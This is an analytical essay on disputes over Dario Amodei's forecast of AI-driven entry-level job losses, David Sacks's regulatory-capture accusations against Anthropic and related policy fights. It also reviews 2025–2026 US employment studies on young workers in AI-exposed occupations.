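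Huang's position on smuggling changed in 2026. Before that year's Computex, he publicly urged Super Micro, which builds servers with Nvidia chips, to tighten its export compliance after a series of smuggling cases (Techstrong IT, 2026). On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed, "regretfully", that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

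NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called the testimony Huang's first public acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China. Huang also testified that he learned in 2024 that the US was investigating whether Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, was diverting chips. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, the same month as Huang's remarks in Paris. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

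Huang's testimony supports what Anthropic said about smuggling in 2025. It bears on the job forecast only as a reason not to take Huang's reassurances on trust when Nvidia's sales are at stake. Thubron thought the head of the company powering the AI boom would always describe its effect on jobs optimistically. Nvidia has reason to fear a public backlash that leads to restrictions on AI. But if employers did replace half their junior staff with AI agents, they would need a huge number of chips, so Amodei's forecast also implies very high demand for Nvidia's products.

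### OpenAI's answer

Sam Altman and Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, also disagreed with the forecast when asked about it later in June 2025, at a live taping of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork. "We have no evidence of this," Lightcap said, adding that he hoped Amodei, as a scientist, would take an evidence-based approach. He said OpenAI worked with businesses of every kind and had not seen them replacing entry-level workers wholesale.

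This was useful testimony about June 2025, but Amodei's prediction covered the following one to five years. One of the hosts replied that listeners had written in saying they had just lost junior programming jobs, which is also only a small piece of evidence.

Lightcap mentioned that about 40% of people worked in agriculture in 1900, compared with 2% today, to make the point that society had coped. But the same figures show that an occupation can lose nearly all of its share of employment when productivity rises, so they support Huang's optimism about the whole economy better than his claim about companies.

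Altman said some companies that expected to need fewer programmers were finding that they needed more, because they could make 100 times as much product with 10 times as many people and earn 30 times as much money. If 100 times the output brings in only 30 times the revenue, the price falls by 70%, and customers would have to buy 100 times as much in response. Demand might grow that much for some software, especially if companies invent new products, but for few other office services.

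Altman conceded more than Huang had. He said that whole categories of jobs might go away, that the change would probably be faster than earlier ones, and that there would be "real pain". But he expected entry-level workers to do best because they are the most fluent with the new tools, while Amodei expects them to do worst because the tools are good at entry-level work. Young employees could well be unusually productive with AI at a company that needs fewer of them, so how entry-level workers fare depends on how many of them companies hire.

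In the Platformer column *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, Casey Newton, one of the podcast's hosts, summarized OpenAI's view that technology takes longer to spread through society than Amodei suggests. Newton disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. Amodei says his range of one to five years already allows for slow adoption, so he and OpenAI disagree about how slow it will be.

In May 2026, Altman said he had thought AI would have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and that he was "delighted to be wrong about this". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) contrasted his remarks with those of Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, who told a Vatican conference the same week that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labor "at very large scale".

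### Is the forecast an advertisement?

Another objection is that the forecast was hype. Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as "trading in hype and doom", which made it nearly impossible for the public to know what was coming. On this view, a warning that Claude might replace junior analysts also promotes Claude to their employers.

This argument has some merit. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and a company would pay a lot for software that could do the work of its junior staff. Amodei's warnings and his expectations for the business both assume that AI will soon do a large share of the economy's work. On the July 2025 podcast he said that, if he was right, AI would within a couple of years be "the biggest source of revenue in the world". The forecast that worried graduates could therefore appeal to investors, which helps explain why Anthropic was able to make such an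 alarming prediction about its own product.

Other facts also weaken the argument that the warnings were hype. Huang and Altman also sell AI to businesses, and they told the public that it would create jobs. If a desire for sales can explain both messages, it does not show which executive is exaggerating. It also does not explain why other executives shared Amodei's fear with Axios only in private, where it could not attract customers. Amodei also proposed a tax on his own company's revenue, which would be unusual if he were only trying to promote its products.

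Amodei's later change of tone is hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported in August that he had toned down the warning and was calling AI a multiplier of output, and that Altman's message had also become more positive as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to go public. If frightening forecasts attracted investors, this would have been an odd time to soften them. The companies may have decided that fear of job losses had become bad for business, or Amodei may have been responding to the lack of visible job losses. In either case, he could have believed the original forecast.

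Amodei told Kantrowitz in July 2025 that there was a 20–25% chance that AI models would stop improving within two years, for reasons such as a shortage of data or computing power. In that case, he said, his warnings would look "totally silly" and people would make fun of him. He also said that the effects on society were harder to predict than the technology. Someone who only wanted to promote Claude would have had little reason to volunteer such large qualifications.

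Some of the exaggeration came from press coverage. Lichtenberg's August 2025 article and Fortune's report a year later both left out "entry-level" and said Amodei had predicted the loss of half of all white-collar jobs.

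## Sacks's charge of fear-mongering and regulatory capture

People who called the job forecast an advertisement thought that fear brought Anthropic customers, while David Sacks thought it brought favorable rules. In a post on 14 October 2025, he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and, as Pietsch reported, called it "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups.

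In two sentences, Sacks made claims about Anthropic's motive, its influence over state legislatures and the effect on startups, and any of these could be true without the others. Jack Clark, whose essay Sacks was answering, called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In a reply on X that Gizmodo quoted, Clark said working with startups had changed the company's views on regulation and the importance of a federal standard.

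### From fear to market power

Sacks explained his reasoning on 3 November on a podcast run by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm also known as a16z. Together with his other remarks that fall, the transcript in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026) gives roughly this argument:

1. AI companies tell the public and legislators that the technology could be catastrophic.

2. Frightened legislators pass rules. They start with safety reports and end by making companies get approval before they release a model.

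3. Complying takes lawyers and lobbyists, which large companies have and new ones lack.

4. Startups fall behind or never begin, and fewer developers release open models.

5. The leading companies, including the one that raised the alarm, face less competition.

Sacks thinks Silicon Valley succeeded because of "permissionless innovation", meaning two people in a garage can build something without asking the government first. He contrasted software with drugs, defense and banking, where he sees few startups. In those industries, he said, the original reasons for an approval soon stop mattering and "it just matters how good your government affairs team is".

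The argument depends heavily on rules growing stricter over time. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic endorsed, requires companies to file reports but not to get approval. Sacks discussed the law in early October, before his post, on All-In, the podcast he co-hosts. He said that if the law only required reporting on safety risks, it would be a bunch of red tape and "it wouldn't be so bad", according to the transcript in Speak AI's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*. He called it "the camel's nose under the tent", because Scott Wiener, the state senator behind it, and his allies had 17 more AI bills they wanted to pass.

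Sacks's evidence that Anthropic itself wanted more than transparency laws came from a question-and-answer session after Clark's talk in Berkeley. Sacks said a lawyer in the audience reported that Clark had called such laws a "stepping stone" to federal approval of new models, and had admitted that making people very afraid was part of the strategy. Sacks considered this a "smoking gun", but he was an opponent relaying one listener's account of the exchange.

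Clark described a political plan in the talk. PYMNTS's *Tensions Flare Between White House and Anthropic Over AI Regulation* (2025) quoted him as saying that the best approach was to tell far more people what AI developers were worried about, ask how they felt, and "compose some policy solution out of it". That matches the first two steps of Sacks's argument fairly well, but most public safety campaigns work the same way, and the plan does not show that Clark expected the resulting rules to favor Anthropic.

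Sacks had a better reason to suspect that Anthropic would accept approvals. Anthropic had defended the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which Sacks described as a system of government licenses for chip sales, and had asked for a tighter limit on unlicensed sales. A company that supports licenses for chips might come to support them for models, although export controls do not stop an American startup from releasing a product at home.

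### Fifty sets of rules

Sacks's most practical objection was to a patchwork of state laws. On All-In, he said that all 50 states had introduced AI bills in 2025, more than 1,000 in total, and that 118 AI laws had already passed. If each state adopted its own version of California's reporting law, a developer would have to learn 50 sets of rules about what to report, to whom and by when. He called this "a trap for startups" and possibly worse than European regulation, because the European Union had at least tried to create a single authority.

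If each state's rules cost a developer $200,000 a year in legal work, complying in all fifty states would cost $10 million a year. That is about 0.14% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $7 billion in October 2025, and half the total funding of a startup that had raised $20 million. An exemption for small companies would remove this difference only if every state included one.

Sacks added that the United States dominated the early internet partly because a startup that won its home market had already won the largest market in the world, while a Dutch or French company had to start again in the next country. A co-host objected that California's separate rules for cars had greatly reduced its smog. Sacks replied that California's market was so big that its standards ended up applying to other states, whether or not they suited them.

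Anthropic largely agreed with Sacks about the patchwork of state regulations. When it endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, Anthropic (2025) wrote that frontier AI safety was best handled at the federal level, but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

Sacks's own examples make it hard to believe that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the frenzy. He told the All-In audience that legislators everywhere felt they had to do something about AI but weren't sure what. The law he criticized most was Colorado's, which passed in May 2024, a year before Amodei's job forecast. It makes both a model's developer and the business using the model liable if its output leads to "algorithmic discrimination", which includes decisions that unintentionally harm a protected group disproportionately.

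Sacks gave the example of a loan officer who considers only credit ratings and savings but whose decisions still turn out worse for one group. He feared that developers would protect themselves by training models to distort truthful answers. This is a serious objection to the Colorado law, but discrimination in lending has very little to do with Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe. At most, he could hold the company partly responsible for SB 53 and any laws that copied it.

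### China and the danger of a few companies

Sacks also feared that regulation would help China, which he called the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise to beat the United States in AI. He told a16z that government approvals can take months or years, while developers release a new model every three or four months. Some applications to export chips had waited two years, by which time the chips were obsolete. Such delays would hurt a company competing with Chinese developers. But SB 53, the law Anthropic had endorsed, does not make developers wait for approval, so this is a much better argument against licensing than against that law.

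Sacks also worried that a few companies, or a government working through them, would control AI. On the a16z podcast, he said the risk to fear was George Orwell's *1984* rather than *The Terminator*. He argued that people will get more and more of their information from AI, so whoever controls the models could censor that information or rewrite history. He believed the government had already pressed social media companies to censor their users, and he thought rules made in a panic would give officials the same power over AI.

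At the time, Sacks saw five major American developers of closed models, with none clearly ahead. He worried that the market would shrink to a monopoly or duopoly, as internet search had, and admitted, "I don't really know what to do about that." He saw open models as a safeguard, because people can run them on their own hardware even if only one large company survives. He regretted that the best open models were Chinese and wanted Americans to build more.

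The concern that regulation could concentrate the AI industry deserves an answer whatever Anthropic's motives are, but regulation is only one possible cause of concentration. Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies can afford it, even where there are no rules.

### The argument in 2023

Technology investors accused AI companies, mainly OpenAI, of regulatory capture well before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In May 2023, Sam Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license AI models. That month, the episode notes of All-In (2023) listed a discussion of the "regulatory capture angle". According to Summify's *E129*, the hosts considered the view that licensing would protect OpenAI's lead, and doubted that any agency could audit open models running on people's own devices. Neither source names the host who made the accusation.

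Sacks's own posts from before he took office are less consistent. When President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, Sacks wrote that America's one unparalleled asset was innovation in "a completely free and unregulated market for software development", and that this had "just ended". But *OpenAI's nightmare* (Goldman, 2024) also described posts, reportedly deleted by Sacks, in which he found "something unsettling" about OpenAI's aim of creating artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. "To the extent it might actually succeed, it's a reason for concern," he apparently wrote. Clark's essay expressed the same unease more strongly.

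Other investors had already made most of the capture argument. In July 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of a16z, had attacked proposals to ban open-source AI as an assault on free speech. He compared companies that ask for AI regulation to bootleggers, who profited from Prohibition, and warned of a cartel. Two months later, Bill Gurley, another venture capitalist, said that leading AI companies were "spreading a negative open-source message" because open models were their biggest threat, according to Fortune (2023).

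This history suggests that Sacks was not simply inventing an excuse to punish Anthropic. It also shows that investors would make the same charge against almost any AI company that asked for rules, so their agreement with him is weak evidence about Anthropic in particular.

### What Sacks's allies added

Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI and former a16z partner, blamed a wider movement. According to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025), he complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" and said safety groups were using their sway in California to regulate the whole country by stealth. He also said that these groups and effective altruists, who try to find ways to do the most good and often worry about AI, had traditionally sided with the left and were angry at losing influence. In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*,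 he urged the groups to talk to people who use and sell AI in the real world.

Krishnan's theory is in some tension with Sacks's, because if advocacy groups were driving state legislation out of conviction, Anthropic was one supporter among many and may not have been its main cause.

Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz were among the hosts of the November podcast, which a16z's *David Sacks* (2025) promoted as exposing a "regulatory capture playbook". One of the hosts went further than Sacks, saying that Anthropic's leaders "don't believe anything they're saying". He argued that if they really thought they were building a monster, they wouldn't be buying chips faster than anyone else or have what he called the worst security practices in the industry.

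Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reached the opposite conclusion about Clark and Amodei. Drawing on long experience of corporate spin, he judged that they "aren't faking it". He also quoted the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who thinks Anthropic's staff are sincere and that this makes the company hypocritical, because building AI while warning about it makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it. Shapira's criticism is more convincing than the host's, since buying chips does not prove that Anthropic is lying. People often join a race they consider dangerous because they think someone worse will win it otherwise.

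The hosts also had a stake in the issue. One of them said a16z was "very aggressively investing" in new companies that build AI models, the kind of business that regulatory capture would hurt.

Elon Musk, who runs Anthropic's competitor xAI, posted a one-word endorsement on X. He is an unlikely ally against AI regulation because he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. He also supported SB 1047, the stricter California bill that preceded SB 53 and that Governor Newsom vetoed.

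### LeCun and the cyber-espionage report

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation a month after Sacks. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported what it called the first cyber-espionage campaign run largely by AI. According to The Stack, the company had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher AI regulation.

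IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* quotes LeCun's reply: "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He said they were using "dubious studies" to scare everyone so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The Decoder linked his accusation to Sacks's, but Sacks had mostly complained about state laws and startups, while LeCun attacked Anthropic's evidence and thought open models were the target.

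A senator's demand for rules after an alarming report is what the capture argument would predict, but it is also what would happen if the report were true and the senator took it seriously. The attackers had used Claude, a closed model, so the case embarrassed Anthropic at least as much as it discredited open models. It helps opponents of open models only indirectly, because Anthropic could cut the attackers off, and nobody can do that once a model's weights are public.

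LeCun worked for a company that had spent billions of dollars on open models, but he has also applied his principle when it helped Anthropic. According to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026), he criticized the US government in June 2026 for blocking foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models and compared the block to banning the printing press.

### Hoffman's defense

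Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI for trying to deploy AI safely, and said that some other labs clearly disregarded safety, citing "bots that sometimes go full-fascist". He did not name xAI, but it was not among the labs he praised. Hoffman disclosed that Greylock, the venture capital firm where he is a partner, had invested in Anthropic.

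Sacks called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Hoffman answered that Sacks obviously hadn't read the post. Neither man said anything useful about regulatory capture, because Sacks attacked Hoffman's politics and Hoffman vouched for Anthropic's character, which cannot show who benefits from a law.

*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* offers a better defense by arguing that a sophisticated capture strategy would probably not make an enemy of the federal government. This counts against Sacks's charge, but less than it first appears to, because he was accusing Anthropic of influencing state legislatures, and a company might do that precisely because it lacked federal allies.

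### Amodei's statement of 21 October

Amodei replied a week after Sacks's post without naming him. His statement had five main parts:

- *Shared aims.* Amodei wrote that Anthropic and the administration both wanted AI to benefit Americans and the country to keep its lead. He listed the company's government work and its public praise for Trump's AI Action Plan, and said it had hired people from both parties.

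- *One disagreement.* He said Anthropic had opposed "a single proposed amendment" in the budget bill, the moratorium. This was accurate about the bill, but Anthropic also disagreed with the administration over chip exports and had endorsed a state law of the kind the White House wanted to prevent.

- *Startups.* SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of startups were customers, so harming them would make no sense.

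- *China.* He argued that the real danger to American leadership was selling China chips that it could not make itself. He said Anthropic was the only frontier company to restrict sales of AI services to Chinese-controlled companies, at the cost of significant revenue.

- *Political bias.* He cited a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found Claude Sonnet 3.5 less politically biased than most major competitors' models. A Stanford study in May of how users perceived bias gave no reason to single out Anthropic. He conceded that no model is balanced in every reply.

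Amodei also quoted Vice President JD Vance twice. Vance had said that AI would probably both help and hurt people, and that the country should maximize the good and minimize the bad. Amodei wrote that this "perfectly captures our view". Quoting Vance was politically clever because it put a senior member of the administration on Amodei's side, but Vance's words were general enough for Sacks to agree with them too.

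The exemption is Amodei's best answer. An exempt startup pays nothing to comply with SB 53, so the law cannot drive out small companies in the way Sacks described. Amodei's point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic needs startups that build products on Claude but has no similar reason to protect startups that want to replace Claude with their own models.

Amodei responded to the concern about a patchwork of state laws by repeating Anthropic's argument that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He did not say what should happen if dozens of states reasoned the same way. He also did not address open models, Clark's essay or whether Anthropic would eventually want the government to approve new models. Those omissions matter because Sacks's argument was mostly about what would come after SB 53. The data on bias concerned a different conservative complaint and were irrelevant to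 the charge of regulatory capture.

### Sacks's denial and his investments

Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic. After Bloomberg suggested that his criticism had fueled federal scrutiny of the company, he wrote that "nothing could be further from the truth" and pointed out that the White House had recently approved the Claude app for government use. According to Nolan, Sacks accused Anthropic of deliberately presenting itself "as a foe of the Trump administration".

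Critics replied that Sacks had commercial interests of his own. His firm, Craft Ventures, had invested an undisclosed amount in Musk's xAI by the time Trump chose him, according to Goldman. In late 2025, five New York Times reporters examined hundreds of his investments, most made through Craft. They concluded that he "has positioned himself to personally benefit" from his government role, Fortune (2025) reported. Sacks denied this, and Altman, Musk and Salesforce head Marc Benioff defended him. StationLM's *OpenAI's Code Red, Sacks vs New York Times, New Poverty Line?* summarizes a discussion of the Times article on Sacks's own podcast, which credited him with selling hundreds of millions of dollars in assets.

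Gizmodo wrote that Sacks's conflicts of interest made his talk of regulatory capture "ring entirely hollow". The conflicts are a good reason to check his claims about startups, since a venture capitalist does better when startups face fewer rules. But they don't make his claims false, just as Anthropic's revenue doesn't make its warnings false.

### "A DMV for AI"

Sacks kept making the argument after he left his White House post. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that when the two companies were pressing for more scrutiny of open-weight models in July 2026, he was among the critics who said their campaign could amount to regulatory capture. In August he repeated the charge on All-In, after the investor Gavin Baker criticized Amodei there, and Amodei responded on X.

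Amodei wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to think all regulation leads to capture, while most other people see it as a limit on corporate power. He thought both views were too simple. He said Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, usually by exempting companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power because of the computing it requires, and said open models only partly solve this because they need computing too.

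Sacks answered that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office that issues driver's licenses and is known for long waits. He wrote that American models would have to wait for testing and approval while Chinese models would not. Kahn replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026) that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that most people are glad the state licenses drivers. He admitted that big chains find it easier to comply with the food safety rules.

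Kahn's examples were restaurants and cars, while Sacks's were drugs and banking. These industries differ mostly in how much an approval costs relative to the size of the business that needs it. A small restaurant can afford a health inspection, but few small companies can pay for years of drug trials. How much an AI regulator would hurt competition therefore depends on whether its tests were closer in cost to health inspections or drug trials, and on whether small developers had to take them.

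Exempting small companies would not settle the dispute over open models, because some of their developers are large. For example, a law might require every large developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. The same rule would apply to all of them, but a company that had published its weights could not comply, while Anthropic could. Amodei said he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks, which could be hard to do in a case like this.

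Sacks said that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while his own side considers it "too powerful to centralize". In November 2025 he had played down the technology's power, telling a16z that people in Silicon Valley were backing away from predictions of imminent superintelligence, but by August 2026 his argument depended on that power. He feared what a government or a few companies would do with such a system, whereas Amodei was worried that anyone could use it once its release could not be reversed.

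## What employment data show about the job forecast

Government surveys and payroll records offer evidence about whether AI would eliminate jobs, and they now cover the first six months of the period in which Amodei said the job losses could happen. Sacks attacked Anthropic's motives and the rules it supported, but he offered no evidence on that question.

### What would count for or against the forecast

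The period Amodei gave runs from May 2026 to May 2030. He said AI "could" eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs or raise unemployment to 10–20%, and strictly speaking, no outcome can refute that. A more useful test is whether the job market is moving in that direction, and fast enough to get there by 2030.

Contrary to the forecast, unemployment has so far fallen, from 4.6% in November 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2025) to 4.0% a year later (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026).

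The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put the labor force at 170.7 million people in October 2026, of whom 7.1 million were unemployed. An unemployment rate of 10% would mean 17.1 million people out of work, 10 million more than in October, and a rate of 20% would mean 34.1 million, 27 million more. The number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 230,000 a month to reach 10% by May 2030, and by about 630,000 a month to reach 20%. A rate of 10% by then is still possible, since US unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% in less than two years around the 2008 financial crisis.

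Losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs would probably not be enough to cause either. Nobody publishes an official count of these jobs, but the number of young workers in occupations with high AI exposure is a rough estimate. AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or is already used for. In the payroll study described below, people aged 22–25 make up less than 10% of workers, and about 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. If the same shares held for all 163.6 million employed Americans, there would be at most 9.3 million such jobs, and losing half would eliminate at most 4.7 million.

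| Scenario | Additional unemployed people | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | – | 4.1% |
| Half of the 9.3 million jobs disappear, and everyone affected keeps looking without success | 4.7 million | 6.9% |
| Bottom of Amodei's range | 10.0 million | 10% |
| Top of Amodei's range | 27.1 million | 20% |

This estimate is crude because it leaves out older beginners and includes some young people who are past the entry level. But losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs would by itself produce 10% unemployment only if the country had about 20 million such jobs, so that 10 million disappeared. The country has only 31.9 million white-collar jobs at every level, by one recent count. Half of entry-level jobs could therefore disappear without unemployment coming close to 10%. To reach Amodei's unemployment range, AI would also have to displace many experienced workers, or the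 lost spending of displaced workers would have to cost other people their jobs.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the study that comes closest to testing Amodei's claim about entry-level jobs. The three Stanford economists first published it in August 2025, and in a version from that November they cited Amodei's forecast as part of the debate they wanted to inform (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025).

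The economists use records from ADP, a company that handles payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. They follow the same group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which gives them data on 3.5 million to 5 million full-time employees each month. They rank occupations by AI exposure and divide the occupations into five groups.

Among people aged 22–25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10%. If both had started at 100, they would now be at 89 and 110, so the paper puts employment of young workers in exposed jobs 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups. It reports no comparable gap among experienced workers.

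They also found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. They cite several studies that agree on this point, including one from 2025 by Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, which tracks AI's effect on the job market.

The gap for young workers was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by about four percentage points in 11 months. At that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030, which is a very large change but still short of half. The pace may not stay constant, however, because Amodei expects employers to move faster once AI agents can work without supervision.

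The gap arose because employers hired fewer beginners in exposed occupations, not because they dismissed the ones they had at a faster rate. The rate at which young people left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. This pattern matches the early part of the sequence Axios described in May 2025, in which companies stop filling openings before they replace existing staff.

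Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from Anthropic's index of Claude use to examine how people use AI in each occupation. Some users hand a whole task to the model, while others work on it with the model. Employment of 22–25-year-olds fell in occupations where handing over tasks was common. A one-standard-deviation difference in how common this was, a typical gap between occupations, was associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth. Where people mostly worked with the model, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers. These results fit Amodei's account fairly well for young workers and Huang's for experienced ones.

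The paper describes its findings as early indicators and says they do not show that AI caused the gap. Large firms and exposed occupations are overrepresented in its sample, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Its main figures also miss most hiring by new companies because they cover only firms that existed throughout the period. However, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young, exposed workers in the US and the UK.

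### Do exposed workers have higher unemployment?

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in a July 2026 essay that AI was having no significant impact on the US labor market so far, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The essay drew on 18 months of the company's research. McCrory used government unemployment data to compare workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers in jobs with fewer such tasks. He found that the first group's position had not worsened relative to the second's.

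He attributed this to the "stubbornly jagged" abilities of AI, which does some parts of a job very well and fails at others. There is no occupation in the Labor Department's database in which Claude handles every task, and people who know a subject well get better results from the model and recover more easily from its mistakes. But McCrory noted that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs had softened over the past year, as the Stanford study found.

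McCrory's conclusion calls for some caution because his employer would benefit if people stopped worrying about AI and jobs. However, it also embarrassed his chief executive.

Four months later, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland reached a different result. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not leaving or losing jobs any faster.

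The economists may disagree because they measure exposure differently. McCrory uses the tasks people actually give to Claude, while Kaymak uses what AI is capable of doing, so an occupation can score high on one measure and low on the other. Neither kind of comparison works well for the people at the center of Amodei's forecast, because surveys usually classify unemployed people by their last job, and a graduate who has never worked doesn't have one. In October 2026, the official survey counted 778,000 unemployed people who were looking for their first job.

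Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoided that problem by looking at all recent graduates. They reasoned that new graduates have the most trouble in the job market during summer, and that 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for its effects to show. Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, had said he worried that unemployment among that year's graduates could be the highest in years even without a recession.

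Recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then added people who said they wanted a job but were not looking for one. This raised recent graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but the broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

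*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tracks claims for unemployment insurance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe related work by Hyman as suggestive evidence that AI-exposed, college-educated workers in California are losing their jobs at higher rates. Insurance claims are good for detecting layoffs but poor for detecting reduced hiring, since people who haven't been hired usually can't file a claim.

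### The missing 1.5 million jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports 31.9 million actual jobs against 33.4 million on the earlier trend, a shortfall of about 4.5%. The researchers say the shortfall came from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

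A trend is a weak basis for measuring AI's effect because office employment could have slowed after 2019 for many reasons, and the comparison has no group of unaffected workers to show how much of the slowdown was general. According to the report, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, or roughly 2%, since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Some of that fall may be a correction if April 2023 was close to the peak of pandemic hiring.

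*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a Burning Glass Institute report, found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3–8% below its average since 2021. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed. According to the report's subtitle, AI is also opening new routes between jobs for those who can reach them.

The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) says about two dozen large companies and philanthropies back the nonprofit. An organization that trains people for an AI economy has some reason to emphasize the disruption, but its report says AI may not explain the whole gap.

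Some official figures are more encouraging. Professional and business services, a category that includes law, accounting and consulting firms, added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026. The category also includes temporary staff and waste collection, so not all of these were office jobs.

### Why missing hires barely raise unemployment

The government counts people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for a job in the past four weeks. An accounting firm might decide not to hire a graduate it would have hired in 2022. If she has no job and keeps applying elsewhere, she is unemployed. If she takes a job in a café, the government counts her as employed. If she goes back to university or gives up looking, she is outside the labor force. The firm hires one fewer graduate in every case, but its decision adds to unemployment only in the first.

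New graduates from the majors most exposed to AI seem to be ending up in worse jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that their initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. This is compatible with Fairlie and Wu's finding that graduates' unemployment has not jumped, since graduates who take lower-paying jobs are not counted as unemployed.

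Workers aged 22–25 are also less than a tenth of all workers. The 11% fall in the Stanford study reduced their total employment by about 6%, before growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss. That 6% is less than 0.6% of employment across all ages. Even if all the missing workers had been looking for jobs, the national unemployment rate would have been only about half a percentage point higher. On the same assumption, the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs would add 0.9 points.

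The unemployment rate leaves out people who stop looking for work, so it can stay low despite much larger job losses. If all 4.7 million people in the table above left the labor force, the rate would rise only from 4.1% to 4.3%, even with half of the jobs in that estimate gone. In October, 6 million people outside the labor force said they wanted a job. Counting them as unemployed would have made the rate 7.4%.

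The latest figures show how misleading the unemployment rate can be. It fell to 4.0% in November because the labor force shrank by about 178,000, which Rainey called the wrong reason for a decline. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Both monthly changes are too small for the surveys to detect reliably, but the labor force also shrank by 1 million over the year.

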